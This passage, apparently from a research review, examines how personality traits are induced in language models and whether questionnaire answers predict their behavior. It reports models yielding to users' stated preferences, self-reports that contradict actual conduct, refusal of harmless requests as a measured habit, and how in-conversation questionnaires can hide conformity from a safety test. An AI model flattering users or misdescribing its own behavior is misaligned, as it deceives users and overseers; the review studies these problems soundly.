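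Zhang and colleagues generated 500 pairs of reactions for each trait, with both reactions in a pair responding to the same situation. In one conscientiousness pair, a boss is counting on someone to finish a project that day. In one reaction the person organizes the work to meet the deadline, and in the other the person procrastinates. A feature that responds to bosses or deadlines should be active for both reactions, so the comparison excludes it. They kept features that were active in at least 80 more reactions at one end of the trait than at the other. They then steered the model with each feature and checked whether the model's answers changed as expected.

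The steering check was necessary because being able to detect a trait does not guarantee being able to control it, as Frising and Balcells also found. One feature was active in 88.4% of the conscientious reactions and 9.6% of the careless ones, but steering with it hardly changed the model's answers.

Zhang and colleagues also rewrote all the reactions to see whether their chosen features depended on particular words. The table shows how many more reactions at the high end than at the low end activated each feature, out of 500:

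| Trait | Original wording | Paraphrased wording |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 157 | 160 |
| Conscientiousness | 316 | 329 |
| Extraversion | 319 | 298 |
| Neuroticism | 274 | 151 |
| Openness | 132 | 95 |

Every feature stayed above the threshold of 80, though the difference for neuroticism fell by almost half. But the paraphrases used close synonyms of the original words, such as "compassion and optimism" for "kindness and hope". The agreeableness feature was most active on words such as "gently" and "empathy", so it could still represent warm language more than a disposition to act kindly. The conscientiousness feature was mostly active on the period at the end of a sentence. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that it responds to the meaning of the whole clause, which is plausible.

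When the model gave advice, steering with the features moved its choices in the intended direction for all five traits, but by very different amounts. The share of extraverted choices was 45% without steering, 66% with positive steering and 40% with negative steering. For openness, the shares were 52%, 54% and 52%. Persona prompting changed openness much more, with shares of 62% in the positive direction and 40% in the negative. All of these are stated choices, because the model was recommending an option to someone else.

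When Zhang and colleagues used contrastive activation addition to induce neuroticism, only 14% of the model's answers were valid. In one example, the model repeated "I feel like I'm stuck in this situation" more than twenty times. Of the valid answers, 93% were high-neuroticism choices, so an experimenter who discarded the invalid ones would have reported a very successful intervention. The comparison may be unfair to contrastive activation addition, however, because Zhang and colleagues used a fixed strength from the original paper and the same layers as their chosen features. A lower strength might have worked better.

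Finally, they steered the model during SocialEval, a test of interpersonal abilities. These are some of the accuracy scores:

| Steered trait | Ability | β = −1 | β = 0 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Anger management | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Agreeableness | Organizational skill | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Conscientiousness | Responsibility management | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Extraversion | Expressive skill | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
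| Extraversion | Ethical competence | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Neuroticism | Responsibility management | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that these gains and losses match findings about people. The results for conscientiousness fit well, because the model became better at tasks involving responsibility and self-control. The results for agreeableness are less convincing. Reducing it hurt anger management, but increasing it improved almost no scores over the unsteered model and lowered several. They don't explain the large drop in ethical competence under extraversion. Some of the changes may also be tiny in practice, since the organizational skill scores are all multiples of one eleventh and the fall from 0.55 to 0.45 could come from a single question. Some matches would probably occur by chance, given dozens of scores and a large psychological literature to compare them with.

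### Comparing the three methods

Researchers disagree about which method expresses a trait best. On a benchmark of situational questions, Feng and colleagues scored Llama 3 8B at 9.60 with steering, 9.61 with fine-tuning, 9.43 with a detailed persona prompt and 8.39 with a single adjective. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), prompts containing examples beat both steering and fine-tuning on open-ended answers. Bas and Novak found that steering was slightly better than prompting for personality traits but much worse for characters such as pirates, which require particular knowledge and vocabulary. A well-written prompt therefore seems to change how a model sounds about as well as the alternatives do. Steering allows finer adjustments than a scale of adjectives because β can take any value, but a smooth change in β can still produce a sudden change in choices, as Frising and Balcells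 saw.

The side effects differ more. Li and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B high neuroticism by three methods, and each gave it the maximum score of 5.0 for the trait on the same questionnaire. Its average score on math problems, which was 59.8% with no induced trait, then depended heavily on the method:

| Method | High neuroticism | Low neuroticism |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 29.1% | 61.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.4% | 65.3% |
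| Direct preference optimization | 22.1% | 62.5% |

Li and colleagues connect the lower scores with evidence that anxiety impairs human thinking. But if neuroticism itself were responsible, supervised fine-tuning should have caused a similar drop. The prompt may have led the model to act overwhelmed, which the fine-tuned model had not learned to do on math problems. Whatever the reason, three versions of the model performed very differently despite having identical questionnaire scores.

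A change in behavior also supports different conclusions depending on the method. After a persona prompt, the model may always just be following the instruction. If a fine-tuned model gives away more money when its prompt doesn't mention a trait, it can't be following a current instruction, but it may have learned to do this from training dialogues in which generous people divided things. To check for this, an experimenter would need to search the dialogues for such cases and train a comparison model on similar text without the trait.

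With steering, the test prompt can be neutral, but the vector may still carry associations from the text used to make it. In *Persona Vectors*, a model following persona prompts writes that text. A "compassionate" vector could therefore contain a tendency to care about others, a gentle vocabulary, or something closer to having been told to act compassionately. A random vector of the same length controls for the general effect of disturbing the model's activations, but not for these associations. The evidence would be more convincing if a vector extracted from situations that never mention money or sharing still changed how the model divides money.

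*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that the activation directions that changed models' reported attitudes to risk were geometrically separate from those that changed their risky choices. The vector with the largest effect on a questionnaire may therefore be the wrong one for studying decisions.

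## Whether questionnaire answers predict what a model does

Researchers who induce a trait usually check it with a questionnaire before they test behavior. The check is informative only if a model that describes itself as cautious also tends to choose cautiously. Two studies by nearly the same team reached different conclusions about whether models do this. Much of the difference comes from how specific the questions were and whether the model could still see its answers when it chose.

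### Broad traits and five measures of behavior

Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models, most of them from the Llama and Qwen families, a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. In separate conversations, the models did four tasks adapted from psychology, which gave five measures:

- Risk-taking: the model sees a description of 32 face-down cards, most of which earn points while a few lose them and end the game. It states how many it would turn over.
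- Stereotyping: the model assigns words such as "joy" and "hostile" to one of two social groups.
- Overconfidence: the model answers factual questions and rates its confidence, which the researchers compare with its accuracy.
- Inconsistency: the model sees its own answer again and gives a second confidence rating, which may differ from the first.
- Conformity: the model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then hears that the user prefers the opposite answer and chooses again.

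These are all stated choices or short answers, not actions.

Han and colleagues used research on people to set the expected direction for most pairs of trait and measure. For example, conscientious people tend to take fewer risks, and agreeable people tend to conform more. They tested whether runs of a model with higher trait scores showed the expected behavior. About 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and about 52% of those were in the expected direction, where chance would give 50%.

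The first percentage is well above the 5% or 10% that chance would produce at the usual thresholds. Some of the excess may come from treating similar runs of one model as independent, but the answers were probably related to behavior. However, human psychology did not reliably predict the direction of the associations. Agreeableness matched the human direction most often, in 12 of its 16 significant associations (75%), and neuroticism least often, in 30%. With six traits, one result as high as 12 out of 16 could easily be luck.

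Larger models' answers predicted their behavior somewhat better. Among the larger models, higher self-reported agreeableness went with more conformity, as it does in people, while among the smaller ones it went with less. But larger models that reported more conscientiousness tended to take more risks, the opposite of what was expected, though this association was weak.

Han and colleagues first presented this work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, and a later version with the same main findings appeared at ICML in 2026. The 18 models in the later version's summary are probably the 12 instruction-tuned models plus the six base versions.

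### Adding a persona

The associations above come from models without an assigned personality. Han and colleagues also used persona prompts to induce two traits. They tested whether the prompt "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate" increased conformity, and whether a "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented" persona reduced risk-taking. They did not test either persona's effect on stereotyping or on the two confidence measures.

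Their analysis runs in an unusual direction. It doesn't estimate how much the persona changed a score. It uses the score to predict whether a run had the persona:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + βz + controls

Here p is the probability that the run had the persona, and z is the score in standard deviations. Each additional standard deviation multiplies the odds of the persona by e^β. The ranges below cover three prompt formats:

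| Persona | Score used to predict it | β | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | 37 to 81 |
| Agreeableness | Conformity | −0.05 to 0.32 | 0.95 to 1.38 |
| Self-regulation | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | 9 to 18 |
| Self-regulation | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 | 0.87 to 1.22 |

If a run has a 50% chance of having the agreeable persona, rating itself one standard deviation higher on agreeableness in the questionnaire raises that probability to at least 97%. Behaving one standard deviation more conformingly raises it to 58% at most.

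We can't tell from these coefficients how much more often an agreeable model gave in. If the scores are roughly normal with the same spread in both conditions, a β of 0.32 corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.3. That effect is small, but it was highly significant with at least one prompt format. The comparison with self-reports is also uneven, because the questionnaire analysis used all six trait scores at once and the behavioral analysis used a single score. The analysis also estimated one coefficient for all the models together, so a persona that increased conformity in some models and reduced it in others could appear to have no effect.

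Han and colleagues' choice of personas and tasks made an effect harder to find. They told models to maximize their points in the card task, so a goal-oriented persona would probably not change how many cards the models picked. They also didn't test a disagreeable persona, which could have changed an instruction-tuned model's behavior more. In Keluskar and colleagues' bargaining test, such a persona nearly eliminated GPT-4o's deals. The results for these two personas therefore don't show that personas in general have no effect on decisions.

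### Asking about the behavior itself

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, June 2026) is a follow-up to *The Personality Illusion* by the same seven researchers and one new colleague. They point out that the Big Five predicts particular behaviors weakly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, so a weak result in models might reflect the questionnaire rather than the models. *The Personality Illusion* also put the questionnaire and the tasks in separate conversations, which makes any connection harder to detect.

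Their alternative was a questionnaire based on the theory of planned behavior, which Okada and colleagues also used to write personas. Every item is about one behavior in one setting. An item for the card task reads, "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently", and then names the game and its 20 rounds, whereas a Big Five item is about whether the model sees itself as talkative.

Each task had two versions of the questionnaire, each naming a different strategy. For the conformity task, one version asked about independent judgment and the other about deferring to the user when uncertain. The researchers scored each model's behavior by how well it matched the strategy in the version the model had just read. They tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Each model ran under 27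 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, which gave about 54 observations per task.

The table shows average correlations between questionnaire answers and behavior. For each task, the Big Five column uses whichever of the two chosen traits predicted behavior better.

| Task | Specific items, same conversation | Specific items, separate conversations | Big Five, same conversation |
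|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Conformity | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.03 |

Within a single conversation, the specific items predicted behavior clearly better than the Big Five did. Their average correlation with behavior was 0.40, leaving out stereotyping, which the researchers treat as outside deliberate control. Of 88 Big Five correlations, only three were significant, and only one of those had the expected sign. The models differed greatly. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.75 across tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged −0.53, so it tended to do the opposite of what it had endorsed.

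Kocielnik and colleagues describe 0.40 as comparable to the correlation of about 0.47 between people's intentions and their behavior. But the human studies measure whether people with stronger intentions act differently from people with weaker ones, while the 0.40 comes from repeated runs of the same model with different prompts and settings. When the researchers compared models with one another, specific intentions were only weakly related to behavior, though 11 models are too few to measure this well.

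### Answers that are still in the conversation

Repeated questions about whether the models would use independent judgment were a strong hint about what to do next, even though nobody told the models to behave consistently with their answers.

The conformity results suggest that the wording of the questionnaire influenced the models' later behavior. The models changed their answers to agree with the user in 0% of dilemmas after the version about independent judgment, 43% after the version about deferring, and 55% with no questionnaire in the conversation. A safety test that asked about independence and then measured conformity in the same conversation would have found none, even though the models would have conformed more than half the time for users starting a new conversation.

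Models' choices shifted similarly in the card game. They turned over an average of 8.1 cards after the loss-averse questionnaire, 18.9 after the gain-seeking one, and 8.9 with no questionnaire. In one round, two of the 32 cards are loss cards. Each safe card earns 15 points, and a loss card erases the round's gains and subtracts another 75 points. Turning over seven cards gives the best average result, about 34 points, while turning over 19 loses about 18 points on average. The gain-seeking questionnaire seems to have pushed models well past the point where turning over more cards raises the average score.

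Even the Big Five questionnaire had an effect, although it doesn't mention any strategy. Models that had just completed it turned over 13.2 cards on average, compared with 8.9 without it, and gave in to the user in 17% of dilemmas, compared with 55%. So if an experimenter checks an induced trait with a questionnaire and then measures a decision in the same conversation, the result reflects the effect of the questionnaire as well as the trait.

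So for conformity, answers and behavior seem to agree because the model stays consistent with text already in the conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether a bigger difference between a model's ratings of the two strategies goes with a bigger difference in its behavior. The correlation was −0.02 for conformity and 0.46 for the card game, so the strength of the model's endorsement somewhat predicted its behavior in the card game. But this test also used a single conversation, and the card game's correlation was only 0.12 when the ratings and behavior came from separate conversations.

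Questionnaire answers about honesty and stereotyping still predicted behavior when the questionnaire and the task were separated. Kocielnik and colleagues interpret both results as signs of stable tendencies acquired in training. They argue that models that reported stronger intentions to avoid bias produced more of it, perhaps as people sometimes do when they try hard to suppress a bias.

The scoring method allows a simpler explanation for the negative correlation. Suppose a model always sorts words stereotypically, but rates "unbiased categorization" at 6 out of 7 and "fast, intuitive categorization" at 3. Its behavior matches the strategy it rated low much better than the one it rated highly. The correlation is therefore strongly negative, even though the behavior never changed and a stronger intention did not lead to more bias.

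The data fit this explanation. In the stereotyping task, behavior was almost identical with and without the questionnaire (a correlation of 0.98), and models that reported stronger intentions were not noticeably more biased. The researchers' plots for honesty, conformity and stereotyping show two clusters, one for each strategy, rather than a gradual trend. The stereotyping result is still useful because it shows that models consistently fail to meet a standard they endorse.

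The honesty correlation of 0.53 could come from the same arithmetic. The honesty task's two strategies, reporting well-calibrated confidence and keeping confidence stable, are not opposites, and a model with fixed habits might match one better than the other. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that their stricter test does not work properly for this task.

### Unstable models or the wrong questions

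The results in *The Personality Illusion* could mean that language models have no stable dispositions, or that they have some but broad personality questionnaires are the wrong way to find them.

In the second study, specific items predicted behavior and the Big Five did not. This is weaker support for the other reading than it seems, because the differences in Big Five scores between runs were mostly noise. A new random seed or a slightly different temperature doesn't give a model a new personality. When the researchers repeated the same settings in another conversation, the correlation between the two openness scores was 0.01, and the most repeatable trait, neuroticism, reached only 0.10. It is like giving one person the same personality test 27 times and using the small changes in their answers to predict when they will gamble. The specific items varied for a real reason, since half of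 them named a different strategy.

Kocielnik and colleagues say they wanted this asymmetry because they were testing specificity. That is reasonable, but it means the comparison shows little about whether broad traits predict behavior when the traits really differ. The associations within individual models in the first study have a similar weakness, since those runs also differed only in prompts and sampling settings.

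Comparing different models is a fairer test of a trait. In the second study, models that scored higher on neuroticism took fewer risks, as the researchers predicted, but models that scored higher on openness were more prone to stereotyping, the opposite of the prediction. Neither result is secure, because the study compared only 11 models.

Contreras gave 25 models a questionnaire written for language models. Its items cover habits that differ between chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The answers formed five consistent dimensions, including guardedness and verbosity. People then used the same dimensions to rate samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests. The average correlation between the models' answers and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

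Guardedness is the clearest example of self-reports failing to match human ratings. Raters agreed on it more than on any other dimension, so the models did differ visibly, but the correlation between self-reports and ratings was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, although self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote.

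This makes it hard to attribute the gap to human vocabulary that doesn't suit machines, but the questions may still have been too broad, because Contreras's items ask what a model tends to do in general. The format also mattered a great deal, since the models' rankings on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios about the same habit (average correlation −0.07). Another weakness of questionnaires, reviewed in *ActTraitBench* (2026), is that models often agree with statements that contradict each other.

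Some behavior in the second study was stable, so the claim that models have no stable dispositions is also too strong. Models stereotyped about as much with a questionnaire first as without one. The correlation between behavior in the two settings was 0.45 for honesty and 0.41 for the card game, but −0.02 for conformity. The conformity result doesn't show that conformity varies randomly between conversations, because one of the two conversations always contained the questionnaire. The researchers would have had to compare two conversations without the questionnaire to test that.

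Kocielnik and colleagues also tried to give the models a more stable identity, using 30 short personas such as "A former Olympic discus thrower". The personas made self-reports more repeatable. For openness, the correlation between conversations rose from 0.01 to 0.61. But the personas did not make specific intentions better predictors of behavior in separate conversations. Without personas, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B showed a reliable positive correlation between the two. With personas, that correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.40 for Claude and from 0.66 to 0.50 for Llama, and no other model developed a reliable positive one.

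The results weakly suggest that broad traits predict behavior better when they actually vary. With personas, and with the questionnaire in the same conversation, openness correlated with risk-taking at 0.21, about as high as such correlations usually get in people. One statistical test found this significantly higher than 0.06, but another did not.

The researchers warn that a company that gives its chatbot a distinctive persona may change how the chatbot describes itself without making its behavior distinctive. Their personas are a weak test of this because most describe a job or a background, and there is no obvious reason why a model playing a discus thrower, for example, would judge its own confidence better or give in to users less. It is easier to predict how a model should behave when its persona is written to be cautious or agreeable, but the only such personas in either study are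 the two in *The Personality Illusion*, each tested on one behavior.

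## Telling a trait effect from obedience and word overlap

When a persona prompt changes a model's decision, the cause may have little to do with personality. There are five main alternatives to a trait effect, and each makes its own prediction:

1. Lexical leakage: the description names or implies the behavior. The effect should disappear once the description avoids every word that matches an available choice. A trait effect should remain.
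2. Obedience: the model reads the persona as an order to bring about a certain outcome. A direct order to do so should produce the same behavior along the way, and choices that the order doesn't cover should stay as they were.
3. Hostile words: adjectives such as "unkind" set off a general reaction, perhaps one that comes from safety training. A polite description of the same trait should have no effect, and hostile words unrelated to the trait should work just as well.
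4. Recognition: the model recognizes a famous experiment and produces the textbook result. The effect should shrink when the same choice appears in an unfamiliar setting without the experiment's name.
5. A biased judge: a second model rates the transcripts and rewards a pleasant tone. Ratings of generosity, for example, should rise while the amount given stays the same.

The problem of biased model judges is the easiest to avoid, because outcomes such as an accepted price or a sum of money need no rating. Where ratings are necessary, a second judge helps only a little. Keluskar and colleagues had Kimi K2.6 relabel messages from programming teams that GPT-4o-mini had classified, and the two agreed on 94% of labels for disagreement and 88% of labels for questions. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4o-mini was favoring the related model GPT-4o, but both judges could still share a preference for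 politeness. In the same teams, hostile personas sharply lowered ratings of planning quality in three of the four models, although only one of the four completed significantly fewer milestones.

### Bargaining with milder words

The bargaining experiment by Keluskar and colleagues tests two of the other explanations, obedience and hostile words. A buyer and a seller with the same persona haggled over consumer products, with 100 runs per condition. The agents called separate software commands to make an offer, accept one or walk away, so nobody had to judge whether they had made a deal. Besides the hostile adjectives, the researchers tried a milder prompt describing someone direct, candid and independent-minded who was "skeptical of consensus" and valued efficiency more than diplomacy.

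The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal:

| Model | High-agreeableness adjectives | No persona | Milder wording | Hostile adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 37% | 16% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 31% | 10% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26% | 18% | 7% | 0% |

The paper gives two baseline deal rates for Claude, 31% in the detailed bargaining results and 40% in a summary of all the tasks, and does not explain the difference. The 95% interval around 31% runs from 22% to 40%, so two batches of the same test could only just differ that much by chance. Claude made far fewer deals with the milder wording, a drop of 21 points from the 31% baseline or 30 points from the 40% baseline.

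Hostile words can't be the whole explanation, because the milder wording also reduced deals in all three models. The evidence is weakest for DeepSeek, where the intervals for 18% and 7% overlap slightly. Hostile words also can't explain why the high-agreeableness adjectives raised Claude's deal rate by 29 points, since none of those adjectives are hostile.

The two prompts differ in more than tone, so subtracting one column from another can't establish that, for GPT-4o, low agreeableness accounts for a 21-point drop and hostile wording for another 15. The hostile prompt includes "uncooperative" and "selfish", which come close to describing how to bargain badly. The milder one replaces them with candor and independence, which are at most a part of low agreeableness, and drops the "very" before each adjective. The milder prompt's wording can also affect bargaining directly, since a deal is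 a kind of consensus and an agent that prefers efficiency might settle or quit quickly.

Another problem is that a deal rate of 16% can't fall by more than 16 points, so the milder wording's share of the total drop depends on the scale. It is 58% in percentage points (21 of 36) but only 28% in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which stretches out differences near zero. A cleaner test would change one thing at a time, for example by adding equally hostile words that have nothing to do with bargaining.

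Keluskar and colleagues also checked whether the hostile agents were simply obeying an implied order not to agree. They told other agents to keep proposing prices but never close a deal. Both prompts leave almost no deals, so the useful comparison is how often agents moved from their opening offer:

| Model | No persona | Hostile adjectives | Order never to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 90% | 63% |
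| DeepSeek V3.1 | 88% | 47% | 87% |
| Grok-3 | 94% | 56% | 70% |

Claude moved in 36% of runs with the hostile adjectives. Under the order, it ended negotiations on the first turn and never moved. GPT-4o and Claude therefore moved more often with the hostile adjectives than under the order, while DeepSeek and Grok-3 moved less often. Grok-3 never made a deal in any condition, so only its offers are informative.

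The control shows that the hostile persona is not equivalent to this particular order, but it does not rule out obedience in general. A model could also read the persona as an order to be selfish and uncooperative, and an agent that obeyed it might well haggle for a while and then accept nothing, as GPT-4o did. The measure is also coarse, since an agent that lowers its price by a dollar counts the same as one that halves it.

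### Descriptions without action words

A direct test for the effect of word overlap is to rewrite a persona without the words that match the available actions. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (*The Story Shapes the Agent*, 2026) built three investigation games with the same structure but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a diamond theft. In each game, an agent could read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move around. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did.

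One sociable persona had a recognizable effect across stories. The researchers measured this by correlating its behavioral profiles in different games, after removing the average effect of each story. The persona's original text said that the character "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion", which points to the talk command. When the researchers replaced this with phrases such as "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", the average correlation with GPT-4o fell from 0.22 to 0.01. A similar rewrite of a second persona, which had originally told the agent to examine each resource once, lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.37.

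Much of the apparent stability of character therefore came from words that matched commands. But the size of the drop is hard to interpret because the rewrite also turned plain English into jargon, and a model may be less able to act on "dialogic sense-making" than on an ordinary description of a sociable person. A persona can also produce consistent behavior without action words. One described as trusting first impressions and moving on quickly contained none by the researchers' count, yet it had the second most consistent profile of the ten tested.

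*Consistent but Biased* avoids the jargon problem by describing traits in everyday language. In this October 2026 experiment, seven AI agents played a spine surgery department discussing 20 published cases. Every run used the same case reports and risk assessments, and only the prompts for the chair, who made the decision, and the deputy chair changed. The researchers wrote each persona once as rules of conduct and once as traits alone. The trait version could not contain "operate", "test", "delay", "family" or any of 15 other words connected with the decision or the meeting.

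| Chair | Operates now, persona as rules | Operates now, traits alone |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 57% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 77.5% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 15% |

Traits alone kept 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant one, so most of the change did not depend on naming the decision. The trait descriptions may still partly imply the decision, though. For example, the autocratic chair is "inclined to stop weighing further evidence" after forming a view, which is close to telling it to decide quickly.

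The chairs did not act out everything in their descriptions. The avoidant chair was described as drawn to spreading the weight of a decision "across as many people as possible". It shifted the decision onto the family in 78% of runs when rules told it to, but in only 7.5% with the trait description. The autocratic chair also kept a backup plan in every run with traits alone, but in only 40% of runs with rules. The researchers suspect that alignment training suppresses conduct that would break medical norms unless the prompt explicitly asks for it. If so, an experiment on misconduct needs both versions of a persona, because the rules version may mostly measure obedience.

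### Naming and disguising famous experiments

Language models are trained on text about many of the experiments that researchers now run on them. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested how much this matters by varying the prompt and the experiment's content. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the experiment was either the textbook version or a disguised one with invented content. Bose combined these variations with no persona, an agreeable persona ("warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly") or a disagreeable one ("skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others").

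One of the experiments was Solomon Asch's test of conformity, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others give the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group. Without a persona, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt described the test as a group task, but conformed 83% of the time when the prompt described it as a replication of Asch's experiment. In the disguised version, which replaced the lines with strings of symbols, naming the experiment raised conformity from 0% to 39%. Two Llama models rarely conformed in any of these conditions.

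Adding the agreeable persona while naming the experiment gave these rates:

| Model | Textbook version | Disguised version |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 97% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 2% |

Llama 3.3 70B's drop to 4% with new content suggests that the persona mostly brought out a response tied to the familiar experiment. The textbook version alone could have led someone to conclude that agreeableness makes the model much more conformist. For gpt-oss-120B, the effect carried over to new content, but the model could still name the experiment, and "values group harmony" is close to an instruction to agree with the group. Bose makes the same point about both personas and treats the results as effects of two sentences rather than of agreeableness.

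The framing experiment is less open to leakage, because neither persona mentions gambling. People tend to choose a sure outcome over a gamble when the description stresses gains, and the gamble when it stresses losses. Bose measured this effect as the rate of choosing the sure outcome under the gain description minus the rate under the loss description. For gpt-oss-120B on the textbook version, the difference was 0.02 without the experiment's name and 0.62 with it. Adding the disagreeable persona to the named version reversed the effect to −0.32.

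This could be because the model recognized the problem, knew the expected result and, with a persona that is comfortable disagreeing, chose the opposite. But that doesn't explain the results without the name, where the disagreeable persona cut the model's choice of the sure option from nearly always to about half the time in both frames. The persona affected a choice that it doesn't mention, though it is not obvious why being disagreeable should make a model choose the gamble more often.

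A persona can also change behavior regardless of its traits. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups, using the textbook version of the task and naming the experiment. The model refused 24% of the time without a persona, 2.5% with the agreeable persona and 1.9% with the disagreeable one. Comparing only the agreeable persona with no persona would have made agreeableness look responsible for the drop. Bose did not test a persona with a name but no traits, which would show whether any identity has this effect. Bose also did not test a wrong label, such as calling the conformity task a study of something else. If a wrong label moved behavior toward the experiment it named, the model would be following the label rather than recognizing the task.

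### Spread to unrelated choices

In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a persona often affects unrelated choices, which it should not do if it works as a narrow order. They described a user as seeking or avoiding risk, then had a model choose for that user between options such as a bright orange phone case and a gray one.

Describing the user as risk-seeking raised the share of bolder style choices by an average of 43 percentage points across eight models available through commercial services, including GPT-5.5. The increase ranged from 10 points for Kimi K2.6 to 80 for Gemini 3 Flash. The effect depended on the persona. In a test with a seven-point scale, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 gave ratings away from the middle of the scale 99% of the time for a risk-seeking user, compared with 12% for a punctual or detail-oriented one.

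To see whether the word "risk-seeking" was responsible, the researchers replaced it. One description said only that the user would accept the chance of a worse outcome for a larger possible gain. Another introduced an invented pattern, "DAX-7", through examples of people who had chosen variable outcomes over stable ones. A third prompt used "ZIV-4", a code with no meaning. The table shows the average change in log-odds for five open models:

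| Description of the user | Riskier choices | Bolder style choices |
|---|---|---|
| "Risk-seeking" | 15.5 | 9.1 |
| Same idea without the trait word | 15.7 | 8.2 |
| DAX-7, defined by examples | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| DAX-7, limited to uncertain outcomes | 9.4 | 1.3 |
| ZIV-4, a meaningless code | 1.6 | 1.6 |

These shifts are very large, since an increase of 9 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 8,000. The invented name worked as well as the ordinary one, so the models were responding to the description's meaning rather than to a familiar trait word. Saying that DAX-7 had no known implications for style removed most of the spread, but it also weakened the effect on risk, perhaps partly because this version left out the examples.

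Stating the user's taste in color was a stricter test. For each question, Ren and colleagues compared the probability of choosing an option for a high-risk user with the probability for a low-risk user:

S = |p(high risk) − p(low risk)|

If a model picks the orange case with probability 0.7 for one and 0.4 for the other, S is 0.3. The researchers counted any S above 0.15 as unwanted spread. When the prompt stated a definite preference, such as muted finishes, at most 3.6% of 477 test cases exceeded this limit in any of five open models. When the prompt said the user had no consistent preference, 38% to 76% exceeded it, depending on the model. The researchers call this difference the neutrality gap.

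The models usually answered correctly when asked what the prompt said about the user's preference, but the risk description still influenced their choices. An experimenter who checks the persona by asking the model about it would miss this influence.

The spread can distort the effect an experiment is meant to measure. In one test, the models chose between a volatile fund and a stable one, and the prompt said the colors of the funds' brochures were random. The risk persona changed the probability of choosing the volatile fund by 95 percentage points when its brochure was vivid and the other muted, but by 69.5 points when the researchers swapped the colors. Three of the five models accounted for nearly all of this gap.

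These prompts describe a user and ask the model to choose on that person's behalf. The model can reasonably guess at the user's unstated tastes, at least until the prompt says that the user has no preference. A model told "you are risk-seeking" has less reason to guess and might show less spread.

### What would count as more than obedience

A prompted trait can only work through the model's reading of the prompt. Ren and colleagues showed this by blocking five open models' attention to the trait description while the models evaluated the options. This removed about 80% of the description's unwanted effect on style, but also nearly eliminated its intended effect on risk. Both effects seem to depend on the model attending to the same text when it chooses.

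Every persona effect therefore involves the model reading the persona and acting on it, and that alone isn't evidence against a trait. It is more useful to distinguish following an order about one choice from working out how a certain kind of person would behave across many. Three kinds of evidence favor the second process, though each has a weakness.

The most direct evidence of a trait effect is a change in behavior that was not named when the trait was induced, because the model has to connect the trait to the choice itself. But it may do so by relying on a stereotype. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reviews research on people's beliefs about which traits go together, which psychologists call implicit personality theory. A model trained on human writing could learn those beliefs and apply them to any character.

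Two results from Ren and colleagues support the stereotyping explanation. First, the base versions of their models, before instruction tuning, already showed much the same pattern of shifts. In the six pairs of models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, shifts in the base version accounted for 62% to 81% of the variance in the tuned version's shifts. Second, when the prompt included 16 examples in which the usual link between the traits ran the other way, the spread reversed in four of five models and roughly disappeared in the fifth. A person who loves bright colors wouldn't stop loving them after hearing that other risk-takers prefer gray, so the models appear to have been updating a guess about a character.

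Acting on a stereotype is still more than obedience, and an operator may not need to distinguish it from having a trait. If a "bold" agent spends a company's money recklessly, the harm is much the same whether the cause is a disposition or a belief about bold people. The cause matters more for predicting what the agent will do, because a few examples or a new label can change the effect of a stereotype.

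A second way to tell a trait effect from obedience is to check whether the behavior varies with the situation. An agreeable person is more likely to do a favor for someone who has just helped them than for a stranger. Bose tested this with a scripted partner who either did or didn't do the model a favor before making a costly request. In both cases, gpt-oss-120B complied 100% of the time with the agreeable persona and almost never with the disagreeable one, so the personas worked like fixed rules to say yes or no.

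The surgical chairs look better on this criterion. Psychologists expect personality to matter most when a situation doesn't dictate what to do. The autocratic chair written as rules raised immediate operations by 44 points in borderline cases and by 28 points in clear ones. But the chair without a persona already operated more often in the clear cases, which left less room for an increase, and each group had only six cases.

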